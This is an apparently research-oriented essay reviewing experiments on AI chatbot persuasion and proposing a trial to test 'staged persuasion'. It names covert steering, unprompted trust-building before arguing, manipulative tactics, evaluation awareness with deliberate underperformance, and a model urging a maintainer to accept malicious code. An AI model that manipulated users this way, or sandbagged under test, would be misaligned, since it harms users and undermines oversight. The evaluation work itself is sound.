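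Views of politicians seem harder to change than views of policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards him, and the effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

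These shifts are small on a 100-point scale but large for politics. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election study, puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report experiments with 19,145 people in which seven newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

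The 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues show how much persuasion depends on the amount of information. Their AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Without that limit, the AI systems persuaded 48% of people who were initially opposed, compared with 24% to 34% for groups of human persuaders.

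The AI systems also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did. Single conversations can therefore change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) similarly found that single conversations with AI increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so neither effect reliably predicts the other.

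Most of the change in attitudes fades. In the two sets of experiments that Hackenburg led, about two-fifths of it remained after a month and a seventh after five to ten months. But when *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025) used an old model, GPT-3.5, to argue about free trade and a legal market in kidneys, most of the changes were still there a week later.

### What people had agreed to

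The people in these experiments had set aside time to take part. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, they were paid online workers who had read in a consent form that they might talk with an AI model, and they were debriefed afterwards. They could collect their fee after two turns of conversation but continued for seven on average, so most were at least willing to go on.

Participants in the election study also knew that they were in an experiment with a chatbot. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain pointed out that they had volunteered, that a controlled dialogue is unlike a campaign, and that the study did not measure real votes. Someone who has agreed to discuss Harris with a chatbot will read what it writes about her, but might close the window if a chatbot brought her up while helping with a spreadsheet.

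Knowing about the experiment could also have made people more guarded, or more likely to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A control group that chats about something else doesn't remove the second problem, because its members have no persuader to please.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

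- The covert group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally.
- The ordinary group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by only 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point, compared with 0.36 SD, or 21 points, for the overt conversation.

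Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If each group had about 1,050 people, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.085 SD, and adjusting for people's earlier answers would make it smaller. The true effect of the covert chatbot could therefore be zero or as high as about 0.12 SD, but even the higher figure is only a third of the estimate for the overt conversation.

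It is harder to tell why the covert effect was so small. The 0.034 SD figure is an average over the whole group, including anyone who never raised the topic and so never saw the argument. The table shows how large the effect on everyone else would have to be to produce that average.

| Share of the covert group that met the argument | Effect on those people that would give an average of 0.034 SD |
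|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |

In the last row, the covert argument would be almost as strong as the open conversation, but nine in ten people would never have encountered it. In the first row, everyone would have encountered it, but it would have had little effect on them. The average is the right figure for judging how much an AI company could shift opinion on a policy by slanting its chatbot's answers, because the company can't make people ask about that policy. But the average could greatly understate the effect of quiet steering on the people it reaches.

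The number of arguments probably matters too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and that the most persuasive models made more than 25 claims in a conversation when told to use information. A chatbot that has to look as if it is answering another question can't make that many. If answers on a 0–100 scale have an SD of 25 to 30 points, the covert effect of 0.034 SD is about 1 point, roughly what three claims would add at that rate. This comparison is imprecise because the rate comes from comparing strategies that also differed in other ways.

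Fading can explain only part of the gap. Suppose people got one equal push each week for eight weeks, and the effect of each push shrank at a steady rate that left 40% after a month. At the end, a little over half of the combined effect would remain. Each push would then have had an initial effect of about 0.008 SD, roughly a forty-fifth of the open conversation's effect. Spreading the same amount of persuasion over two months would have reduced the covert chatbot's effect by about half, but the observed gap was about nine-tenths.

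The open conversation's effect is largest straight afterwards and then fades too. If it faded as it did in the earlier experiments, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 after a month and 0.05 after half a year or more. It would then be close to the covert effect, which could keep growing while people still used the chatbot. Over a few years, steady covert pressure might match an occasional open argument, although eight weeks of data are a weak basis for that forecast.

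How to interpret the small effect also depends on whether people noticed the steering. If they did, they may have discounted the arguments, and an operator might do better with subtler ones. If they didn't, the arguments were too few or too weak. Tang and Shin (2026) argue in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising. But an argument about economic policy is harder to hide in a conversation than a brand name in an answer about running shoes.

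### Did familiarity help the open argument?

The overt group went through something like staged persuasion. Its members used a chatbot for eight weeks while it argued for nothing in particular, and then it openly tried to change their minds in a conversation. The 21 points are not necessarily the result of two months of trust.

The trial can't support that reading, because no group had the open conversation with a chatbot they hadn't used before. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla wanted to compare covert with overt persuasion, and their three groups were enough for that.

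Other experiments give a rough idea of how far an unfamiliar model might have shifted opinions. If the SD is 25 to 30 points on a 0–100 scale, 0.36 SD is 9 to 11 points. The unfamiliar models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* averaged 9.4 points, so eight weeks of use seem to have added little. That would fit what Jones and colleagues found with shorter contact, where people trusted a new AI adviser so readily that a good record added little trust.

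But among people who disagreed with the chatbot at the start, the average effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* was 15.2 points, or 0.5 to 0.6 SD. If the open conversation in the eight-week trial also argued against people's existing views, the familiar chatbot did worse than an unfamiliar one. The experiments also used different issues, models and questions, and people in different countries may respond differently. The issue alone can make a large difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the lead of AI systems over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policies. A gain of two or three points from familiarity would be undetectable in a comparison this loose.

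The switch in the trial was also gentler than an operator's would be. The purpose of the open conversation was clear, so people had less reason to feel that the previous eight weeks had been a trick. If an operator used the same chatbot to spread a falsehood and users found out, they might feel tricked.

### Is exposure the bottleneck?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies. These experiments measure what happens once someone is in a persuasive conversation, but outside a survey, a chatbot can't force its users into one. If users don't choose to have that conversation, the chatbot can only work its arguments into other topics, which had very little effect in this trial.

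Kalla also worked on the benchmark in which AI models outperformed campaign advertisements, so the dispute is not over whether chatbots can persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* itself raises the same concern. Its models were most persuasive in long conversations full of information, which few people may want in their free time.

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign but modest, given that AI can produce arguments for almost nothing.

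A small average effect can still matter if enough people receive it. Suppose an operator controls a chatbot with a million users, and the results of the trial carry over. Covert steering would change the answers of about 10,000 people. An open conversation changes 21 answers in every hundred, so about 48,000 users, or just under 5%, would need to have one to match that total. Using the figures in SDs, the threshold is about 9%. If fewer users than that would sit through an open argument, quiet steering would change more minds in total, even though it is much weaker per person.

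A shift of 1 point is also about the most that political advertising achieves. "Little effect" is a fair description next to the 21 points, but a campaign might be pleased with it. However, the operator has to control a chatbot that people already use for other things. An AI company does, as does anyone who has tampered with its model or runs a popular app, but a foreign influence operation with a thousand fake accounts does not.

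People also encounter political AI without looking for it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that campaigns send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, that campaigns and covert operations reportedly use AI to text with voters, and that social media users call AI systems into public arguments. These encounters are more open than covert steering and less voluntary than signing up for a survey. Neither kind of experiment measures how long people stay in such encounters.

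Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI systems that out-persuade experts, yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that these systems are persuading people outside studies. The lack of evidence counts against very large effects, which somebody would probably have noticed. It counts less against small ones, because nobody could detect a 1-point shift in an election result without a randomly chosen comparison group that the AI hadn't tried to persuade.

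Reports of AI influencing people outside experiments mostly concern other tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists false identities for job applicants, recruitment by extremist groups and faster production of propaganda. It also describes an incident in the institute's own testing in which a model tried to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. That model needed to convince only one person, who was already reading messages about the project. The exposure argument is about mass opinion, so it is much less reassuring in a case like this.

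The argument also suggests that a harmless phase could help a persuader by securing attention, even without building trust. If attention is scarce, a chatbot that people already open every day for recipes and tax advice would give the persuader reach, even if harmless use made each argument no more convincing. That reach might not survive the switch to persuasion. When Instagram influencers abruptly took up politics, even their long-standing commenters engaged with them less, and a chatbot that began to lecture its users might lose them in the same way. We can't tell from the overt group how many people would have left, because the conversation was part of the trial.

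### One issue and one covert method

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested only one economic policy and one way of arguing covertly, so quiet steering might still work better in other cases. The choice of topic is the more important limit. Many people can use a chatbot for two months without mentioning economic policy, but they are likely to ask about health, money, shopping or their relationships. A chatbot that quietly favoured one diet or one bank would have many more chances to steer them.

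The method also made the chatbot's task hard by having it always argue against what the person already believed. An operator could instead strengthen the views of people who already agree. In the election study, talking with a chatbot that shared a voter's preference made that preference stronger. An operator could also try to change behaviour. Effects on attitudes don't predict effects on behaviour, so a chatbot that barely changes anyone's opinion of a policy might still get some people to sign a petition about it.

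Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a chatbot influences people when it doesn't openly argue for a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for a position with models that discussed the issue with whatever political lean they already had. Only the models told to argue changed people's views. For the other models, the results ruled out any effect as large as the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

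By contrast, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that people's opinions shifted when they talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, even when the model had no instruction to persuade them. Using voice may have made a difference, or their opinions may have shifted because they spent several minutes thinking about the question. The whole conversation was about feminism, so participants had far more exposure to the topic than someone who reads a passing remark about it in an answer about something else.

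People may also become more agreeable towards an AI system over time. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged news stories with an AI system's help over a month. By the fourth week, they expressed agreement with it in 28.5% of cases, up from less than a quarter at the start. They questioned it more often at first and then slightly less. If covert steering benefits from this kind of habit, its effect should grow with use, and eight weeks may be too short to see that growth. But this AI system was helping people spot false stories. They may have agreed with it more because they had found it useful, and nobody tested whether they would also have accepted bad advice.

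The reply therefore limits what the trial can rule out, but it isn't evidence that another topic or a planned switch would work better. The closest the trial came to a planned switch was the open conversation at the end, and its effect was about as large as a chatbot can achieve with someone who has never used it before.

### Four weeks of argument in Italy

*Talk2AI* also tracked change over time, although its chatbots were far from subtle. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four conversations, a week apart, with the same AI model about the same topic: climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. They knew they were talking to an AI. Each session lasted ten turns and began with the participant writing at least 50 words on the topic.

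The models had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, keep replies to about 100 words, and never let the person change the subject, but they had no position to defend. The website also encouraged participants to challenge the model, for example by asking whether it was sure. The sessions were therefore closer to a weekly debating exercise than to a campaign.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that people's convictions stayed fairly stable from week to week. If repeated argument wore people down, those convictions should have weakened. Like the eight-week trial, this result shows that more sessions don't automatically produce more persuasion.

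The measurements make the agreement less impressive than it sounds. After each session, participants rated how convinced they were of their "initial arguments". But each session opened with a fresh statement, so someone who changed sides in the second week could have argued for the new side in the third and felt just as sure. Participants also rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion, but not in which direction, so someone who became more worried about the climate could give the same score as someone who became less worried. The study had no control group, and people are not always good at judging how much they have changed.

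Carrillo and colleagues also found that people who reported changing their minds tended to trust AI models more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy thinking hard about problems. A statistical model that combined such traits with people's backgrounds and behaviour in the chats explained about a third of the variation in reported change. Staged persuasion would need this link between trust and reported change, but the link is only a correlation. People who tend to give high ratings may have reported both more trust and more change.

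Dropouts could also have affected the results. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions, and the researchers kept 770 after checking the data. People who found the chatbot irritating or unconvincing could easily quit, so those who stayed were probably more receptive. The dropout rate also supports the exposure argument, because about seven in ten people did not finish four conversations even though they had signed up to talk with an AI model.

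The dataset could still help separate the effect of trust from the effect of repetition. Participants rated their trust in AI models before every session, so researchers can check whether a person whose trust rose from one week to the next also reported a bigger change of opinion in the session that followed. Comparing people with themselves would control for lasting differences between trusting and distrustful people, but an enjoyable conversation could have raised both ratings.

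## How should evaluations test for persuasion that begins with trust-building?

An evaluation can measure what trust-building adds only if some people get to know an AI system first, others don't, and all of them then read the same argument. Google DeepMind's study of manipulation had more than 10,000 participants, but none of them used the AI system more than once. A trial with a month of contact would need a few thousand people. Simulated users cost much less, but they can't yet show how a real person reacts to a familiar chatbot.

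### What developers and regulators check now

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its safety framework. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and so add to the risk of severe harm. That wording could cover repeated contact, but Google DeepMind doesn't specify how many interactions or over how long. It calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't recommend costlier security, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to unfold slowly.

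Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test against this threshold. Some of the 610 participants talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured whether participants' opinions had changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures. It did not differ significantly from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results were not close to the level that would have led Google DeepMind to investigate further.

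*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, or read cards. The researchers told some versions of the chatbot to use manipulative tactics. They gave others a hidden goal but told them not to deceive anyone.

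The chatbot had the most influence over investments and the least over supplements. Results from India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A long-horizon evaluation on one topic in one country would therefore be weak evidence about other topics and places.

The study also counted eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. In conversations about policy, the chatbot used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Counting tactics would work even less well for staged persuasion. A month of friendly help with recipes contains none of the eight, so the count would miss a chatbot that had not yet switched to persuasion.

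In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that Google DeepMind had released the materials for these studies, so other researchers could add a harmless phase. The company plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents next, along with more sensitive subjects such as deeply held beliefs, but King does not mention longer contact.

Other developers differ in how they treat manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it with cybersecurity and weapons as a dual-use capability to assess. Anthropic tested written arguments on people in 2024 and, according to Noels and colleagues, found that Claude 3 Opus was about as persuasive as human writers. Because reading one argument involves no relationship with the model, this test does not cover persuasion that begins with trust-building.

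OpenAI once rated GPT-4o's persuasive abilities a medium risk, as Cheng and You (2025) note in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. But in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the capabilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It chose to handle the risk through usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. These steps can stop an operator who gets caught, but they don't measure how much more persuasive an argument becomes after a month of contact.

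The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories with the most capable models agree to assess. It highlights influence over several turns of conversation, but a developer could test that in a ten-minute chat, so the code doesn't clearly require a second session. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause such harm in a trial, so any test has to use smaller effects as a guide to larger ones.

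Timing is also a problem, because Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first release outside the company, and a trial with four weeks of contact and a one-month follow-up takes at least two months. A developer could run the long trial on a model that is already public and keep the short test for each new one. This would work if the persuasive benefit of familiarity depends more on people than on the model, which the developer could check by repeating the long trial every few model generations.

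### Three questions that need different tests

Whether AI systems pose a risk of staged persuasion depends on three separate questions:

- Can a model exploit trust if someone tells it to?
- Does a model plan a harmless phase unprompted when it has a distant goal?
- Does ordinary helpfulness create trust that others can exploit?

A scammer who already has a plan for gaining and exploiting someone's trust needs only a model that can follow it. Researchers could measure this ability by instructing a model to befriend people for a month and then persuade them. Developers can reduce the risk by training models to refuse such instructions and by monitoring accounts, but neither helps once someone has copied or downloaded the model.

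Unprompted planning is when the model chooses a method that nobody has suggested. An advertiser might ask an assistant to increase sales by the end of the quarter and never mention friendship. If the assistant decided to spend six weeks winning people's confidence first, the advertiser might not know. Refusing to follow scam playbooks would not prevent this, because nobody gave the assistant one.

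An assistant can earn people's trust through months of honest, ordinary help. A new owner, a hacker or an advertiser could then change its instructions to exploit that trust. A model could do well on both of the other tests and still leave its users exposed to this. The remedy is to limit who can change the assistant and to tell users when it has been changed.

The trial described below can test for both exploitation on instruction and trust from ordinary use, but unprompted planning needs a separate test. In one version, the assistant receives its aim on the first day and can use the month to prepare. In the other, an ordinary assistant receives the argument only on the last day. If both versions persuade people equally well, preparation adds nothing to the persuasive effect of ordinary good service.

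### Would a model plan a harmless phase by itself?

Researchers could give three copies of a model the same job as an everyday assistant for four weeks. One copy has no other goal. Another has to get the user to choose a particular savings account by the end of the first session. The third has the same goal, but the user chooses on day 28, and the model can argue for the account at any time before then.

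The main measurement is when each copy first promotes the account. If the copy with the distant goal starts in the first session, it has no harmless phase. If it waits, it may only be waiting for the subject of savings to come up, so researchers need to compare it with the copy without a goal. Signs of preparation would include asking more about the user's finances than the copy without a goal does, or being unusually careful with answers the user can check.

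Evaluators could also raise the value of the final choice. In the coin game, an honest start was worthwhile only when the later lie was worth more than twice as much as the earlier one. A model that reasons about trust in this way should wait more often before arguing when the final choice is worth more, and argue sooner when the user might leave after a week.

Some evidence suggests that models can be persuasive without much planning of this kind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people and OpenAI's o3 model try to win a listener over to one of three policy proposals. The listener didn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals. The persuader had to choose which of these to reveal, because two particular facts would lead the listener to the persuader's proposal, but all four would lead to a different one.

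When the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well as long as it could see what the program knew and wanted. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. But when the listeners were people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see what the listeners knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues think it succeeded through rhetoric rather than by working out what was in the listener's mind.

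A high score in a single-conversation test is therefore weak evidence that a model would plan a harmless phase. Newer models may plan much better than o3, a 2025 model with many successors that can work on a task for hours.

Training could also teach a model to wait. Cheng and You describe a theoretical result in which the persuader does best by withholding information until the listener is about to stop cooperating, then releasing some. In their experiments, they rewarded models for moving a simulated listener's opinion, and after this training a small model became about as persuasive as much larger ones. They did not check whether the models began with harmless content. But a reward based only on a person's final opinion does not favor arguing early, so a model could learn to wait if waiting worked on the listeners it trained with.

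Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes, in its assessment of weapons risks, a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. In a four-week test, a model has many more chances to detect that its user is artificial or that every user asks about savings on the same day.

### A trial that separates trust from persuasion

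The trial needs two assistants, A and B, that run on the same model but have different names, designs and conversational styles. It would have five steps.

1. Ask participants for their opinions on about ten issues, one of which the later argument will address.
2. Randomly assign half of them to use assistant A for ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, on tasks such as planning meals and filling in forms. The other half do the same tasks without an AI system.
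3. On the last day, randomly choose whether A or B presents an argument of about 200 words. The wording is the same for everyone.
4. Measure belief, behaviour and trust. Then let people discuss the argument with the assistant and measure belief again.
5. Ask about the issue again after one month and after six months.

In one half of the trial, people spend a four-week harmless phase with assistant A, so they know A but not assistant B. People in the other half skip this phase and know neither. Researchers would still label A "familiar" and B "unfamiliar" in both halves. This second group shows whether A is more convincing than B for a reason other than familiarity, such as a better name.

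The table gives invented results, in points of opinion change on a 0–100 scale.

| | A presents the argument | B presents the argument | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks with A | 11.0 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| No harmless phase | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

A leads B by 2.5 points among people who know A and by 0.5 points among people who don't. The 2-point difference between these leads is the effect of getting to know A. This contrast comes closest to isolating trust in a particular assistant.

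The bottom row alone would show only that A is slightly more convincing to people who haven't used it. The column for A would show that four weeks with A added 3 points, but that includes any change in people's attitudes to AI in general. People who had used A were also slightly more open to B, so the column for B puts this general effect at 1 point.

An operator cares about the full 3 points. If trust in A carried over completely to B, the difference between the two leads would be zero even though the harmless phase had worked. Researchers should therefore report both figures. The general effect may well be small, because many people in the group without a harmless phase will already have used other chatbots for years.

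The design is more efficient if half of the people in the harmless phase get to know assistant A and the other half get to know B. Each assistant is then familiar to some people and new to others, so any advantage in A's name or style cancels out. Researchers can compare familiar with unfamiliar assistants within the four-week group and use the other participants only to measure the general effect.

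Replacing someone's assistant on the last day could itself annoy them and make B less persuasive. Comparing them with the group that had no harmless phase can't correct for this, because that group's assistant isn't replaced. Researchers could reduce the problem by telling everyone at the start that a different assistant may handle some sessions.

The fixed argument matters because in a live conversation, people may ask a familiar chatbot more questions, which would give it more chances to argue. With a fixed text, any difference must come from how people receive it. The discussion afterwards is closer to real use, but the researchers should give the notes from earlier sessions to both assistants or to neither. Otherwise they would be testing the effect of an assistant's knowledge of the person along with the effect of trust.

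### What to measure

Evaluations should measure how far a person's belief moves along the full scale. Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether people crossed the midpoint of a 0–100 scale or became surer of the side they were already on. Someone who disagreed with the chatbot and moved from 10 to 49 would count as unmoved, while someone who moved from 49 to 51 would count as persuaded. This measure is easy to explain, but it discards information needed to detect small effects.

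To measure behaviour, the same study asked people to give up part of a bonus for a cause or product. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants not to leave the browser window, to keep them from looking the charities up. That restriction would not work for a month, so a long trial should use real charities and petitions and make it equally easy to support either side.

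Trust questionnaires are useful but not enough, because warmth can make people like an AI system without making them trust its advice. Researchers could also ask every participant to estimate something unrelated, such as the length of a river, then show them the AI system's estimate and measure how far they revise their own towards it. These tasks should come after the questions about belief, so that they don't affect the main result.

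Averages can hide differences between people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their opinion after every message from a chatbot. About half hardly changed their opinion, while the others shifted a lot early on and then drifted partly back. Familiarity might also affect people unevenly, making a minority much easier to persuade. However, asking repeatedly can encourage people to keep their answers consistent, so evaluations should ask only some participants after each message.

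### How many people it needs

If researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the effect has to be about 2.8 times as large as its standard error. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from one trial to the next.

The standard error of the difference between two groups of n people each is √(2/n) standard deviations. Detecting a difference of d standard deviations requires d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so each group needs n = 15.7/d² people. A difference between differences combines four averages instead of two, so its standard error is √(4/n) and each of the four cells needs 31.4/d² people. For an effect of 0.1 SD, a simple comparison needs 1,570 people per group, and a difference between differences needs 3,140 per cell.

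The first survey can reduce these numbers. If people's initial answers correlate 0.8 with their final ones, they explain 64% (0.8²) of the variation in the final answers. Only the remaining 36% can obscure the effect, so researchers need only 36% as many people.

| Effect to detect | Per cell, without first survey | Per cell, with first survey | Four cells, with first survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 785 | 283 | 1,130 |
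| 0.1 SD | 3,140 | 1,130 | 4,520 |
| 0.05 SD | 12,560 | 4,520 | 18,090 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If opinions have an SD of 25 points, 0.1 SD is 2.5 points, slightly more than the invented effect in the earlier example. A trial with 1,130 people per cell would have a margin of error of about 0.07 SD, so even if it found no effect at all, it would rule out a gain larger than that.

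A correlation of 0.8 may be too optimistic, because at least four weeks separate the two surveys and people's opinions on subjects they rarely think about are unstable. With a correlation of 0.6, the trial would need about 2,010 people per cell. Researchers can raise the correlation by asking several questions about the same issue and averaging the answers.

The version in which each assistant is familiar to half the users is much cheaper because it needs only the simple comparison within the four-week group. With 565 people using a familiar assistant and 565 using an unfamiliar one, it could detect an effect of 0.1 SD. Paying participants £10 an hour for 20 ten-minute sessions would cost about £33 each, or under £40,000 in total, before surveys and staff. Most AI developers could easily afford that, but keeping people in the trial would be harder.

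### People who leave

In *Talk2AI*, about seven in ten people did not finish four weekly sessions. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 3,670 people for every 1,130 who finished. Dropout might be higher with daily sessions, although good pay and a useful assistant would help.

Recruiting more people makes up for the number who drop out, but it doesn't correct the bias that dropout introduces. The users who remain after a month will probably like the assistant more than average, so comparing them with everyone in the other group would make the harmless phase look more effective than it is.

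For this reason, researchers should wait until the last session to randomly assign participants to the familiar or the unfamiliar assistant. Most of those who were going to drop out will have left by then, so the comparison between the two assistants is fair. It applies only to people who stay with a chatbot for a month, but those are also the people an operator would still be able to persuade.

The comparison with people who had no harmless phase can still be biased if the two groups drop out at different rates. Giving both groups the same tasks and pay should make those rates more similar. Researchers can also ask everyone to complete the final survey, including people who stopped using the assistant in the first week, and analyse them in the groups they were randomly assigned to. This gives a less biased estimate than analysing only the people who finish, but it measures the effect of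 offering a harmless phase, which is smaller than the effect on those who complete it.

### Consent, debriefing and safe topics

Participants can't give proper consent if they believe they are only testing a meal planner. But if the researchers announce that the assistant will try to persuade them on day 28, the study can no longer test persuasion that participants don't expect. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone at the start that an AI system may try to influence their opinions at some point, and that the researchers will explain the details afterwards. The warning may make people more guarded, but it affects every group equally. The secret experiment on r/changemyview, which researchers ran without asking for consent, caused anger.

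Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, written information and a compulsory quiz to make sure they had understood. Longer trials should debrief participants at least as carefully. Some will have confided in the assistant or grown fond of it, so they should be able to delete their conversations, withdraw their data and say goodbye to the assistant.

Debriefing conflicts with measuring how long persuasion lasts. If researchers correct a false claim on the last day of the study, a survey a month later measures the effects of both the persuasion and the correction. If they wait until after the survey to correct it, anyone they persuaded spends that month believing it.

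Researchers can limit the harm by choosing the argument carefully. For the long follow-up, the assistant could present accurate arguments about a minor policy on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether libraries should charge for late books. Leaving people somewhat more favourable to library fines for a few months does little damage. For false claims, researchers could use invented products, measure the effect at once and debrief people before they leave. Neither test would show how long the effect of a false claim lasts.

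Neither version reproduces the decisions that cause the most concern, such as how to vote or whether to send someone your savings. When the stakes are high, people may be more careful, or a familiar assistant may influence them more because they have nobody else to ask. The researchers could vary the size of the bonus, within limits an ethics committee would accept, to see whether higher stakes weaken or strengthen the assistant's influence.

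### Can simulated users do the job more cheaply?

A chatbot playing a user can complete four weeks of conversation in minutes, needs no debriefing and never drops out. Evaluators could easily run thousands of these simulated users in each experimental condition. Google DeepMind already uses simulated users to count how often a model uses manipulative tactics, but it uses real people to measure whether those tactics work.

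*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, by Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), comes close to a simulated version of the trial. They ran conversations between two copies of the same model, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. Before one copy tried to change the other's mind, the researchers had the two exchange three rounds of friendly messages, supplied a friendly script, or told the listener that it trusted its partner. The argument stayed the same in each case.

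All these methods made the listening model significantly easier to persuade, on disputed factual questions and on which of two politicians had done more good. A similar result in people would be strong evidence that a harmless phase makes persuasion easier even when it is unrelated to the later argument.

But the experiment did not test what happens when an unfamiliar persuader takes over after the friendly exchange, a condition that would be easy to add. A pleasant conversation may make a model more agreeable towards anyone, rather than make it trust its partner in particular. The choice of model to simulate the user could also determine the result, because between 36% and 78% of attempts on the disputed questions succeeded without any trust-building, depending on the model.

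Buyl and colleagues also asked the models how much they trusted their partners and had them play investment games. The ways of building trust that most raised one kind of measure often barely changed another, or lowered it. Asking simulated users whether they trust an assistant could therefore mislead a developer about whether it can persuade them.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues compared simulated users with people and found that ordinary chatbots simulate people poorly. The chatbots responded too readily to a persuader that only repeated its claim. In one case, repetition alone moved a simulated user's opinion on internet censorship from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments hardly moved it.

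They then built a simulated user that keeps track of several related beliefs. The program splits each message into claims, works out how far each claim should move each belief, and then writes a reply. Real arguments moved its beliefs more than repetition did. An AI judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for how human-like they were, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for ordinary simulated users.

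The choice of simulated user also changed which persuader seemed best. Of six persuaders, the one that only repeated its claim ranked first or second with ordinary simulated users but last with the new kind. A developer using the wrong simulation could send the weakest persuader to a human trial and leave out a stronger one.

The new program is still far from able to replace people in a trial of trust-building. It predicted particular people's opinions only slightly more accurately than ordinary simulated users did, and Moore and colleagues treat that comparison as a pilot. More importantly, their model doesn't include trust between the user and the persuader, so its simulated users can't show a benefit from four weeks of friendly contact. If a programmer adds a rule that trust grows by a certain amount each day, the results will only reflect that rule.

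Simulations can also predict effects that don't exist. Noels and colleagues describe a study by Doudkin and colleagues in which simulated users responded strongly to personalised chatbots that promoted environmentally friendly behaviour. Real people who used the personalised chatbots showed no significant change compared with people whose chatbots weren't personalised.

Simulated users are better suited to testing for unprompted planning, because researchers are then studying the persuader's behavior. The simulated user only has to keep up a believable conversation long enough for researchers to see whether the model holds back from persuading at first. The results still need checking against conversations with real people, because Akbulut and colleagues found that their chatbot used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users.

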